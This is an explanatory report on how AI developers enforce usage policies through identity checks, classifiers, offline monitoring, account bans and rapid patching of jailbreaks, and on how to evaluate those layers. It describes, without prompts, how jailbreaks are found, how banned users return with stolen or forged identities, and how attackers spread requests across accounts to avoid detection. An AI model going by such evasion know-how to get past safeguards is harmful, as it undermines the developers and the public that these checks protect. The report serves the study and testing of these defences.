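# Evaluating account enforcement, identity verification and rapid response as safeguards against AI misuse

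## What account enforcement, identity checks and rapid response do

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, prohibit some uses of them, including writing malware for an attack and planning a biological weapon. They enforce these rules partly by training the models to refuse such requests. They also check who some of their users are, monitor accounts over time, ban those that break the rules, and change their safeguards when somebody finds a way past them.

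Account-level enforcement means action against a user's account (a warning, restriction, suspension or ban) because of how someone has used it, rather than blocking a single request. Identity verification means checking that a user is a real person or organisation and is who they claim to be. This check is also the central part of the "know your customer" (KYC) rules that banks follow. Jailbreaks are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. In rapid response, the developer detects a new jailbreak in use and quickly changes the safeguards so that it and its variants stop working.

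Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gave an early public list of such layers, meant for models that might significantly help people with a basic science education to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Two of the six layers use classifiers, which are separate AI systems that sort text into allowed and forbidden. One set blocks answers in real time, and a more powerful set reads conversations afterwards. The other four layers are manual vetting of the users whom Anthropic exempts from the blocking, payments to outsiders who report jailbreaks, contractors who watch forums and black markets, and a plan for rapid response. The list does not include bans, which belong to the older baseline standard that the six layers build on.

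For more recent practice at another developer there is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that OpenAI published with its first model to reach the level of hacking ability it calls Critical. Most of the same layers are there, and OpenAI gives restrictions and bans a heading of their own, "actor level enforcement". In roughly the order in which a misuser would meet them, the layers are these:

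| Layer | What it acts on | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Identity verification | A person or organisation | At sign-up or at a later trigger |
| Refusal training | One request, in its conversation | As the model answers |
| Real-time classifier | One request and the answer to it | Before the answer is complete |
| Offline monitoring | Stored conversations | After the answer has gone out |
| Human review | A flagged account and its history | After a flag |
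| Warning, restriction or ban | The account | After review, or past a set threshold |
| Appeal | The decision to ban | When the user asks |
| Patch | The safeguards, for all users | After the developer learns of a jailbreak |

Refusal training and real-time classifiers deal with single requests, while offline monitoring, review and bans deal with an account and its activity over days or weeks. A patch changes the system after an attack has succeeded, rather than acting on a particular user.

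### From sign-up to ban and back

Suppose a man with a science degree but no laboratory experience wants a model's help with a biological weapon. The man, the developer and the dates in this example are invented, but OpenAI or Anthropic has described each safeguard he encounters.

A person opening an account may well not be asked for identity documents. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a help page for users of its Claude models, says users may have to verify their identity to use certain capabilities or during a routine integrity check. They then need an original government photo ID and perhaps a live selfie, which an outside firm, Persona, collects and holds. OpenAI asks for such documents "occasionally", according to *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*. These checks establish who a user is but not what they intend, so someone with no record can pass under their own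 name. The checks become more useful if the developer bans that person, who then has to return under another identity.

The model refuses his first, blunt requests, so he rewords them. Rewording sometimes works, so developers add other systems to catch what the model misses. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes real-time classifiers, themselves language models, that read the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of harmful information, which at first covered only biological weapons. For Astra, OpenAI uses a fast classifier to pick out messages that touch on hacking or on dangerous biology and chemistry. These go to a slower model, which is trained to reason about OpenAI's policy and can block the answer. For higher-risk uses, other classifiers monitor the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to each word). When the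 pattern looks dangerous, the system holds back the text until a separate check determines whether it is harmful.

On 2 March, after weeks of trying, the man finds a wording that gets past both the model and the classifiers. Its usefulness to him depends on how many other requests it works for. A jailbreak is universal if it works for most harmful requests in a domain, and Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks that are also "highly effective", meaning that the answers stay detailed and accurate. These are much rarer than jailbreaks in general. In a public challenge on an earlier version of the classifiers, 339 people got past them on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Four got answers to all eight, and each needed an estimated 33 hours or more. Anthropic later deployed smaller classifiers and warned that they might be less robust than this result implied.

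The man is now getting answers, so the safeguards that act on single requests have failed, and those that remain depend on his record. Offline monitors can check stored conversations with stronger classifiers than a live service could use, because no user is waiting for a reply. Anthropic writes that these monitors perform better, but they act too late to stop the answer in question, and limits on data retention and privacy restrict what they can cover. Flagged activity then has to be interpreted. OpenAI sends accounts that cross a risk threshold to a deeper automated review, and only "in certain cases" to a person. The company writes in *Our commitment to community safety* that it looks at context because automated systems can detect a worrying signal but miss the intent or nuance.

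A ban is the most severe of several possible responses. On Astra, OpenAI may first monitor the account more closely, switch it to stricter blocking, or cut off only its access to frontier biological or hacking capabilities. It may also invite the user to apply for trusted access, which gives vetted users capabilities or lighter safeguards that other users do not get. Stricter blocking makes the model's refusals depend partly on the account's past behaviour.

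Businesses that connect their own software to a model through an interface called an API get more notice. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5 first receives an error and a warning email. It loses access to the model if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. Because one organisation may serve many people, OpenAI also lets it label its traffic by end user, so that OpenAI can act against one person without affecting the others.

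The man gets no such notice. On 8 March a reviewer reads his conversations, and on 9 March the developer closes his account. OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately once it finds a bannable offence, and it may also ban the person's other accounts. The man appeals through a form like the one in Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, but he loses. Some appeals succeed. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* reports 11.4 million bans, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals for the first half of 2026.

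The developer still has to deal with the jailbreak. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how such cases usually proceed. Investigators work out what the actor did and, where the evidence allows, who he is. They ban the accounts, use their findings to change classifiers, policies and product safeguards, and share those findings with governments and others where relevant. In the man's case, the improved classifier goes live for every user on 12 March.

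A banned user may return a week later with a new email address. OpenAI tries to detect and stop new accounts opened by people it has banned. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the return of an influence operation, probably of Russian origin, which used ChatGPT to write video prompts that seemed intended for other models. A user banned from one service can therefore turn to another. Displacement is misuse that moves to another account, service or model instead of stopping, and a developer that counts only its own bans will not detect it.

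### Wrong flags and missed accounts

An abusive account is one used for activity that the developer's policy prohibits, and the base rate is the share of all accounts that are abusive. A detector can miss abusive accounts or flag innocent ones. Its recall is the share of abusive accounts that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged accounts that are abusive. Its false-positive rate is the share of innocent accounts that it flags.

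A detector with a very low false-positive rate can still have very low precision when abuse is rare. For example, if a service has a million accounts and 100 are abusive, the base rate is 0.01%. A detector that flags 80 of those 100 has a recall of 80%. If its false-positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 innocent accounts. Reviewers then receive about 1,080 accounts, of which 80 are abusive, so precision is about 7%. If the developer banned every flagged account without review, it would ban twelve or thirteen innocent users for every abusive one.

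A practical reason to offer review and appeals is that account enforcement can mistake legitimate work for misuse. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" in fields where legitimate and harmful work look alike, and acknowledges that its automated systems may flag some valuable defensive work.

### How long a jailbreak stays open

Discovery lag is the time from the first use of a jailbreak, or the start of an abusive operation, until the developer notices it. Time to patch is the time from when the developer notices a jailbreak until an effective fix is live. For a jailbreak, the two add up to the exposure window, the whole period in which people could use it.

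The man first used his wording on 2 March, the reviewer noticed it on 8 March, and the fix went live on 12 March. The discovery lag was six days, the time to patch was four, and the exposure window was ten. Banning him on 9 March did not shorten the window, because anyone he had shared the wording with could keep using it until the 12th.

Developers can find jailbreaks sooner by looking in more than one place. Besides monitoring its own traffic, Anthropic offered outside researchers between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak, and hired firms to look for jailbreaks on sale or in circulation. In May 2025, it stated that it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, but that an attack exposing a deeper flaw might take weeks to months to address. Attackers need no jailbreak when the classifiers are down, and Anthropic considered any outage that let harmful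 requests through to be similar to, but worse than, a period when a universal jailbreak was available.

### Why developers rely on these layers

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims to have a model that nobody can jailbreak. "No classifier is perfect," Anthropic wrote when it switched on its new protections. By then, outside researchers and other testers had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks. When discussing Astra, OpenAI said that some universal jailbreaks will likely exist for any model built on deep learning. It aims to raise the evasion cost, which is the time, money and skill a misuser needs to get past safeguards. Some misusers may still get past them however high that cost is, so developers also need a way to respond when that happens.

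The case for these safeguards rests on the claim that serious misuse takes a long time. After consulting biosecurity specialists, Anthropic concluded that a non-expert trying to build a weapon would need substantial guidance, with dozens of queries over weeks if not months. The work demands knowledge and skill, fails often, and tends to have steps at which people get stuck. If that is right, a jailbreak that lasts ten days is far less useful to an attacker than one that lasts a year, and every further question gives monitors another chance to detect the misuse. OpenAI similarly hypothesises that someone attempting biological misuse would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting. It therefore worries less about a single answer getting past one layer of safeguards and relies on "refusals, blocks, and bans" to make progress harder. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a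 non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, makes the same argument but takes it from OpenAI's analysis, so it adds little independent support.

Anthropic aimed to make highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks rare, and forecast that they would be available on roughly 10 to 20% of days, or fewer. If each one worked for ten days, a new one could appear every 50 to 100 days. The forecast covers only jailbreaks that anyone could find with an internet search, not those that a misuser discovers and keeps secret. Anthropic considers such a secret discovery unlikely, because the misuser would have to be well ahead of everyone hunting for jailbreaks to publish them or claim the reward.

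The argument from long projects has weaknesses. Anthropic acknowledges that someone might extract a good plan in a short time and then carry it out over months without the model. It provisionally set such cases aside and claims less assurance against them. Even a long project may go unnoticed. Sixty queries over two months is about one a day, perhaps from an account that otherwise looks ordinary. OpenAI also lists as a threat users who split a harmful task into individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products.

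The argument is weakest for hacking. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra found several unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and built a working exploit within 12 hours. If misuse took six days to discover, someone with that kind of help could finish on the first day. Bans and patches would then come too late for the first victim, though they might protect later ones. Most of the protection against such fast work has to come from real-time safeguards and from limits on who gets the capability. OpenAI reserves its most sensitive hacking capabilities for vetted users.

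## Planning the evaluation: what ordinary red-teaming leaves out

Developers test their safeguards mostly by red-teaming, in which a group of people attack a system and report what got through. People attacking a language model usually try to get answers that the developer's policy forbids. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) object in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that such exercises end once harmful content appears, without measuring how much it would help somebody do harm. Stopping then is also too early to test bans, patches and checks on returning users, which usually come later.

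### Why testers seldom meet a ban

In May 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers had prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off account bans for them, which makes sense if the aim is to find as many weaknesses as possible. The testers produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, but with bans switched off, the exercise could not measure how much bans slow an attacker down.

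Late in the collaboration, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI concluded that monitoring would probably catch a malicious user and eventually lead to a ban. This is plausible, but OpenAI inferred it from the number of flags. Its ban system was off, and nobody measured how long a banned attacker would need to return.

Researchers who test a model without such an arrangement have the opposite problem. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) warned that developers may suspend or close the accounts of people doing evaluations, and *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) warned that they may also face legal action. A researcher who loses an account learns that a ban is possible, but can't tell from one case how often bans happen and then has to stop the work.

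Leaving bans on for hired testers has a similar drawback. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* that testers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks, and that the results become more volatile. One tester might lose an account on the first morning and another after three weeks, and much of the difference would be luck.

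Public safety documents reflect this gap. The results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) come from offline evaluations unless OpenAI notes otherwise. In the safeguards chapter, OpenAI reports several tests of refusals and classifiers but none of restrictions or bans, which it describes at some length.

### What a test copy cannot contain

Red-teaming also tends to change the safeguards being tested. UK AISI and OpenAI met about once a week, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards between rounds of testing. Later, UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking. OpenAI then made several updates, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking the final version. The six-hour figure therefore applies to safeguards that OpenAI has since changed. A post on the forum LessWrong, *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, raises the same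 problem about an earlier product. OpenAI fixed the flaws that testers found, so it is unclear how hard it now is to find flaws. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes a similar process, in which government testers attacked successive versions of its classifiers before and after deployment.

These repairs improve security but complicate measurement. Evaluators measuring resistance to jailbreaks need a version of the system that stays fixed during the test, while those measuring rapid response need the repairs to happen, along with a log of when each report arrived and each fix went live.

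Detection is harder to evaluate, because it depends on the ordinary users who surround an abusive one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) mentions automated systems that look across conversations for unsafe patterns that no single moment would reveal. A red team working on a separate copy of the service can show whether such a system notices the red team, but not how many innocent accounts it would flag or whether reviewers would find the abusive account among them. Anthropic planned to run its monitoring classifiers on the systems used for its jailbreak rewards, which should give some idea of recall. But nearly everyone on those systems is trying to break the safeguards, so the exercise is of little use for estimating precision at a realistic base rate.

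OpenAI's "deployment simulation" is the nearest offline substitute for real traffic. OpenAI took past conversations between users and GPT-5.5, removed the model's last reply, and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one. To check the method, OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 redo its own replies and compared the rates of forbidden content with the real rates. The estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2, and by more for rare kinds of content, which OpenAI mostly attributes to noise. The method is reasonable for forecasting how a new model will answer. But because only the last reply changes, it cannot show what an abuser would do after a refusal or a ban, or how suspicion would build up over an account's history.

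Testers also have to obey the law. The quickest way for a banned user to return may be to buy a stolen account or submit a forged passport, and a hired team cannot simply do either to measure how long it takes.

Finally, red-teaming cannot measure deterrence, because every member of a red team is there to attack. Identity checks and the threat of a ban may put some people off before they type anything. Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number of serious attempts each year, so their estimate also leaves out any such effect.

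### Testing jailbreaks and bans separately

Clymer and colleagues, who include researchers from UK AISI and the non-profit Redwood Research, offer a way round several of these problems. They wrote a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. It describes a hypothetical developer whose safeguards are much the same as those of Anthropic and OpenAI, with daily patches. The developer tests bans separately from nearly everything else, and can test patching separately too.

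In what the paper calls the main evaluation, experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents the path to a particular harm. Testers then try to get the protected model to fulfil them, in any order and wording. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). After each hour of work, the developer records how many requests each tester has got the model to fulfil so far.

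When a tester in this evaluation does something that would have led to a ban, the developer tells them, adds time to their score and lets them keep using their account. The added time counts against them, so they still have a reason to avoid detection.

To determine how much time to add, a second team carries out the ban evaluation, in which it tries to get past identity verification and obtain a new account. Experts estimate how long this would take by routes that would be illegal to try. Clymer and colleagues think one such evaluation is enough for a given set of identity checks, and that existing studies might already provide the result.

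The total for one tester is then:

total hours = hours spent jailbreaking + (number of would-be bans × hours to replace an account)

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that a tester fulfils every request after 40 hours of jailbreaking and would have lost six accounts to bans. If replacing an account takes 5 hours, the bans add 30 hours, for a total of 70 hours. If it takes half an hour, they add 3 hours, for a total of 43 hours. Bans make up 43% of the first total and 7% of the second.

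The output is a curve, so it matters when the bans occur. Suppose four of the six came before the first useful answer, while the tester was still experimenting:

| Illustrative tester | First request fulfilled | All requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of jailbreaking | 25 | 40 |
| Would-be bans so far | 4 | 6 |
| Total at 5 hours per ban | 45 | 70 |
| Total at half an hour per ban | 27 | 43 |

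Bans delay the first answer by 20 hours when accounts are expensive and by two hours when they are cheap. Clymer and colleagues feed curves like these into a model of how much the AI adds to the risk of large-scale harm.

Converting bans into hours loses some information. A stolen account may cost money but take almost no time to get, and a new identity check may mean two days of waiting but only ten minutes of work. The evaluator has to decide whether to count working time or calendar time, and how to convert money into hours. Six accounts bought together may also cost much less than six times the price of one. The hypothetical developer's safeguards also include reports to the police, and hours are a poor measure of a ban that comes with one.

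At least one real programme divides the work in a similar way. OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty that accepts reports of ways to evade suspensions and bans. Jailbreaks are outside its scope, and OpenAI handles some of them in separate private campaigns. Reports to the public programme could help with a ban evaluation if OpenAI also recorded how long each method of evasion took and what it cost.

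### Choosing the adversary and the testers

The adversary in the safety case is a novice with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. Clymer and colleagues want testers who are better at jailbreaking than this person, so that any error makes the safeguards look weaker than they are. It's less clear how to achieve this in the ban evaluation, because a skilled jailbreaker may never have bought a stolen account, which a petty fraudster might do in minutes. A law-abiding team could easily overestimate the cost of a ban and so make the safeguards look stronger than they are. The ban team therefore needs people who know identity fraud, and the experts judging illegal routes should look for the cheapest one that the chosen adversary could plausibly use. A cost estimated for novices would not apply to a criminal group that already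 has a stock of accounts.

Testers also need a reason to try hard. In the safety case, contractors receive a flat wage plus a bonus for results, and members of the public receive money only for requests they fulfil. The developer drops contractors who do much worse than the others, and no contractor may hold shares in the company. Anthropic estimates that its top reward comes to $520 an hour if a good universal jailbreak takes a skilled person 50 hours. That is a decent incentive to find jailbreaks, but if the reward doesn't depend on avoiding detection, testers may set off far more flags than a careful attacker would.

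The size of the penalty for a ban also affects how cautious people are. Someone who expects to lose 5 hours to a ban will work cautiously, while someone who can replace an account in half an hour may accept repeated bans. The number of bans in the main evaluation therefore depends partly on the result of the ban evaluation, so it is better to run the ban evaluation first, or to run the main one with both a high and a low penalty.

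Cheap accounts also make it easier to spread requests across accounts so that none looks suspicious. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) acknowledges that its tests of user-level defences assume the provider can link an attacker's activity to something stable, such as an account. It suggests that developers make disposable identities harder to use, for instance with stronger identity or payment checks. If the main evaluation allows each tester only one account at a time, it will miss this tactic, and the count of six would-be bans may be too high or too low.

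Clymer and colleagues would give testers whatever a novice could get, including other AI models, a cash budget and jailbreaks sold on black markets. Testers should also know at least as much about the safeguards as an attacker would. UK AISI knew much more than an attacker would when it tested OpenAI's safeguards, and it did not face bans. Both advantages probably made its work faster than an outsider's, so its results are more likely to understate than overstate the effort an attacker would need.

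### What to write down before testing begins

UK AISI published general guidance on this in February 2025. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, by whom, and on what assumptions.
2. List the safeguards planned for the deployed system.
3. Gather evidence that they are sufficient, using third parties to produce or assess it.
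4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim.

In the second step, UK AISI distinguishes three kinds of safeguard. System safeguards stop people with access to the model from getting harmful behaviour out of it, access safeguards keep people who would misuse the model out entirely, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two kinds working over time. By these definitions, a classifier is a system safeguard, identity verification and bans are access safeguards, and rapid response is a maintenance safeguard. A June 2025 report by the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by AI companies, also treats access controls as a separate class. Such classifications at least make it harder to present a jailbreak test as a test of every kind of safeguard.

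The third step allows red-teaming of all the safeguards together or of individual components. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which introduced the safety case in May 2025, is more definite. It says that testing everything at once is often impractical, so developers can test components separately and then combine the results. The safety case also goes beyond the five steps by measuring safeguards in terms of an attacker's effort. That September, UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre examined how far the practices used for disclosing software flaws could work for AI safeguards, which is mainly relevant to the fourth step.

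The choice of harmful requests can change the result enormously. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker reports that the same model took about five hours to jailbreak on a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. An evaluator who chose the requests after seeing such results could report almost any level of protection. The same goes for the cost of a ban, so a plan for testing these layers should settle at least the following in advance:

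| Decision | What can go wrong if it stays open |
|---|---|
| The adversary's skill, budget and supply of accounts | The evaluator applies a novice's cost per ban to a professional |
| The requests, and the score that counts as fulfilled | Easier or harder requests change the hours |
| The version of the safeguards, and how to log changes | Hours spent on one version count as evidence for another |
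| What triggers a would-be ban, and after what delay | A strict rule in the test produces bans that the live service would not |
| How many accounts a tester may use at once | The test misses attackers who spread their requests |
| How experts will estimate illegal routes | They choose a cost that gives the desired total |
| How much effort would be enough | The developer sets the bar at whatever the test found |

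Experts should give their estimates before they see the results of the main evaluation, and each should record a range and the reasons for it.

### Whether added hours are evidence

A sceptic could object that the tester in the example worked for only 40 of the 70 hours, and that the other 30 came from a multiplication. The safety case describes a hypothetical developer, so a real developer can't take a measured figure from it. The expert judgements may also matter most for the illegal routes, where they are hardest to check, because those routes could well require the least effort.

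Recent jailbreak times make this objection more serious. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, cites the six-hour figure for GPT-5.5 and reports that UK AISI jailbroke Anthropic's Fable 5 within hours for single exchanges and within days for longer tasks in which the model acts on its own. If the tester in the example had needed six hours instead of 40, with the same six bans at 5 hours each, bans would account for 30 of the 36 hours, and most of the claimed protection would rest on the number that nobody had observed directly.

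But leaving bans out also assumes that getting a new account takes no time or money. The evaluator can count the bans that would have happened, provided the detection system is running and the rule for a ban was fixed beforehand. The ban team can time the legal routes to a new account, but it remains uncertain how much time and money the illegal routes take, and whether the ban count and the measured times can simply be combined.

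One sensible approach is to report the 40 observed hours separately and work out how much the conclusion depends on the time added by bans. Suppose, again for illustration, that the developer had decided in advance that 60 hours of effort would be enough. The six bans would have to add the other 20 hours, an average of 3 hours and 20 minutes each, and the ban team can test whether they do. If it finds one repeatable way around a ban that takes an hour, the total falls to 46 hours and the claim fails. If neither the team nor the experts can find a way that takes less than four hours, the claim has some support, though only for that adversary and those identity checks. If the developer had required only 35 hours, the jailbreaking alone would have met the target and the time added by bans would not have mattered.

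So the objection succeeds against a developer that picks 5 hours because it sounds reasonable, but it is much weaker against one that has tried to find a faster method. OpenAI's inference from moderation flags is closer to the first case, because OpenAI didn't say how many bans there would have been or how much each would have hindered the user.

Even a careful ban evaluation assumes, without testing it, that the live service would have imposed the bans when the test counted them. The test may count a ban at once, whereas human reviewers might take days to reach the account. Covert live tests, in which authorised testers use the production system without telling the staff being tested, can check part of this assumption.

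## Measuring how well abusive accounts are detected

Everyone in a red-teaming exercise is an attacker, so the evaluator can count how many of them the detector flags. On a live service, the evaluator first has to find out which users are abusive. Measuring detection there involves defining the abuse, choosing a unit to count, establishing the ground truth (the best available determination of whether each account was abusive), sampling both flagged and unflagged accounts, and reporting precision and recall with a margin of error. Recall is very hard to estimate when abuse is rare, though precision is still fairly easy.

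### Deciding what to count

A recall figure for "abuse" means little unless the evaluator specifies which kinds of abuse it covers. According to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026), Anthropic may ban users for repeatedly breaking its usage policy, signing up from an unsupported location, or being under 18. A detector could be very good at spotting underage users but fail to detect people writing malware.

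Even within hacking, measured accuracy depends on which tasks count as misuse. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) counted capture-the-flag exercises, which are legal puzzles that involve breaking into a practice system, as forbidden so that they could test a monitor on realistic tasks. They said they were not claiming that a real service should refuse these exercises. On a service that allows them, the monitor's alerts would be false positives.

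The evaluator also has to choose whether to count accounts, people, organisations or networks. Suppose a scam group runs 20 accounts and the developer bans 15 of them. Recall is 75% if the evaluator counts accounts. If the evaluator counts networks, recall is 100% when one ban is enough for the group to count as found, but 0% when the group has to be stopped, because five of its accounts are still running. Published totals also use different units. Dataconomy's *This is the kind of request that gets you banned by OpenAI* (2025) reports that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks since February 2024, a total that can't usefully be compared with a count of banned accounts. Counting accounts is best for estimating how much reviewers will have to read, while counting people or networks is better for judging how much misuse has stopped.

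### How a low base rate affects precision

The earlier example, with 100 abusive accounts in a million, gave a precision of about 7%. Suppose, again for illustration, that the service has 10 million accounts and still only 100 abusive ones. A detector with 90% recall and the same false-positive rate of 0.1% flags 90 of those and about 10,000 innocent accounts. Its precision is therefore:

90 / (90 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

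More generally, if *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When abuse is this rare, halving the base rate roughly halves the precision, even with the same detector. Testing on an unrealistic mix of accounts hides this effect. In a test on 1,000 abusive and 1,000 innocent accounts, the same detector would flag about 900 abusive accounts and 1 innocent one, for a precision of 99.9%. Its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 110,000 for half of its flags on the full service to be right.

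A precision of 0.9% may still be acceptable if people review every flagged account before any ban. At 15 minutes per account, the review would take about 2,500 hours, or 28 hours for each abusive account found. That is a lot of time to spend finding a spammer, but perhaps not much to find someone working on biological weapons.

The evaluator can estimate precision by reviewing a random sample of flags. A sample of 1,000 would turn up about nine abusive accounts, which gives a 95% confidence interval for precision of roughly 0.4% to 1.7%. The sample has to be random because reviewers who start with the most alarming cases will overestimate precision.

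### Why random review cannot measure recall

In this example the detector missed ten abusive accounts, which are somewhere among nearly 10 million unflagged ones. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 unflagged accounts, chosen at random, and find no abuse. If 0.1% of unflagged accounts were abusive, the chance of finding none would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. By the usual standard, the review rules out any rate above 0.1%. (A handy shortcut for this limit is three divided by the sample size.)

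But 0.1% of 10 million is 10,000 accounts. The detector found 90 abusive accounts, but the evaluator can't tell whether it missed none or 10,000, so recall could be anything from 0.9% to 100%. A bigger sample hardly helps, because reviewers would have to read about 2.6 million accounts, most of them belonging to people who have done nothing wrong, for a 95% chance of seeing even one of the ten missed accounts.

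Random sampling works much better for common violations. Facebook's *An Update on How We Are Doing At Enforcing Our Community Standards* (2019) distinguishes how much Facebook took down from prevalence, which covers violations it had not yet identified. Facebook regularly samples the posts and other content people view and checks the sample for violations. It put the prevalence of fake accounts at 5% of monthly active accounts. At that rate, a random sample of 3,000 accounts would contain about 150 fakes and would narrow the true share to roughly 4.2% to 5.8%. On the illustrative AI service, a sample of the same size would have only a 3% chance of containing any abusive accounts.

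Facebook's figure also depends on its definitions. In its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, Meta, Facebook's parent company, counts both accounts created to break the rules and personal profiles that represent a business or a pet. Social Media Today explains that the 5% excludes accounts Facebook blocks at sign-up, which numbered about 2.2 billion in one reporting period. An AI developer copying the method would need to decide whether to count such accounts. It would also face a privacy problem, because nearly everything it would want to sample is a private conversation, whereas Meta excludes private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct from its prevalence figures.

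Outsiders can check some of this work. In *How Does Facebook Measure Fake Accounts?* (2019), Alex Schultz, then Facebook's vice president of analytics, wrote that independent verification of the company's methods was important. Meta (2022) published an auditor's opinion that the company had stated its enforcement metrics fairly for the last quarter of 2021. The auditor judged the metrics against specified criteria, so the opinion is better evidence that Meta counted correctly than that it chose the right things to count.

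### Other ways to estimate what the detector missed

Instead of sampling evenly, reviewers can concentrate on the accounts most likely to be abusive. In stratified sampling, they divide the unflagged accounts by risk score and read a larger share of those just below the threshold for a flag. With the same 3,000 reviews, the illustrative service might get this result:

| Risk score | Unflagged accounts | Reviewed | Abusive accounts found | 95% upper limit on abusive accounts |
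|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 2,000 | 2 | about 30 |
| Middle | 990,000 | 700 | 0 | about 4,200 |
| Low | about 9 million | 300 | 0 | about 90,000 |

The two abusive accounts suggest that about ten lie just below the threshold, which is useful when deciding whether to lower it. But only 300 reviews were left for low-scoring accounts, and the upper limit for those accounts is nine times what plain random sampling gave for the whole service. Stratified sampling therefore gives a usable recall figure only if the evaluator assumes that low-scoring accounts contain almost no abuse.

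Careful attackers try to make that assumption false. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied accounts that Anthropic had banned for hacking and found that the most dangerous users often looked ordinary in the type and number of techniques they used. A score based on those measures would have ranked these users too low.

Evaluators can also run known cases of abuse through the detector, using either past cases or test accounts planted in the live service. If the detector flags 45 of 50 known cases, its recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 78% to 97%. The result applies to other abuse only if the known cases resemble it. Past cases that the same detector caught will make it look better than it is, as will cases that engineers used to tune it. Cases first reported by a victim or the police are a harder test.

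Another method, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Biologists catch some fish, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose the detector finds 90 abusive accounts, while investigators working from separate leads find 20, of which 18 are among the 90. The estimated total is:

(90 × 20) / 18 = 100

This puts the detector's recall at 90%, though with only 20 accounts in the second catch, the confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%. The calculation also assumes the two searches are independent. If another 200 careful abusers escape both the detector and the investigators, the estimated total stays at 100, but the true recall is 30%. The problem is worse if investigators start from the detector's own flags, so a developer using this method has to record what led to each discovery.

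Evaluators can also use outside reports to check a detector, by counting how many of the reported accounts it had already flagged. This assumes that reported abuse is typical of all abuse, which is doubtful for AI services, where the victim of a phishing email rarely knows which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it at all.

According to Meta's *Scam Protection Center*, Meta removed 1.1 billion fake accounts from Facebook in the last quarter of 2025 and found 99.90% of them before anyone reported them. That percentage covers only removed accounts, so it would be the same however many fake accounts Meta and its users both missed. People can easily mistake it for recall, which does depend on the number missed.

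A developer should also check that someone reads the reports it receives before using them to estimate recall. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested OpenAI's reporting form for EU users in September 2025 and published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Those reports concerned harmful answers from ChatGPT rather than abusive accounts.

For the illustrative service, the evaluator could report a precision of 0.9% (0.4% to 1.7%) and a recall of 90% (78% to 97%) on seeded cases. The evaluator could add that random review could not rule out another 10,000 abusive accounts.

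### How labels go wrong

So far the calculations have treated the reviewers' verdicts as correct. When abuse is rare, even a low error rate can produce more false findings of abuse than true ones. Of the 1,000 flagged accounts in the sample, nine are abusive. If reviewers also misjudge 2% of the innocent ones, they count about 20 more as abusive, which raises the measured precision from 0.9% to 2.9%. Among the 3,000 unflagged accounts, three such mistakes would suggest that the detector had missed 10,000 abusers. Every finding of abuse therefore needs a second reviewer who doesn't know the first reviewer's verdict.

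Circular labelling happens when the labels depend on the detector they are supposed to test. If a developer bans only accounts that its detector flags, then treats every ban as proof of abuse and every other account as innocent, the detector will appear to have perfect recall. Showing reviewers the detector's risk scores causes a milder version of the same problem.

Using AI to label the sample can also make the measurement miss the same violations as enforcement, if the AI systems used for each have similar weaknesses. Meta announced in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that AI will help it measure the prevalence of violating content, while it is also deploying more advanced AI to enforce its rules. This may well make the measurement better, but people should label part of the sample without help from either system.

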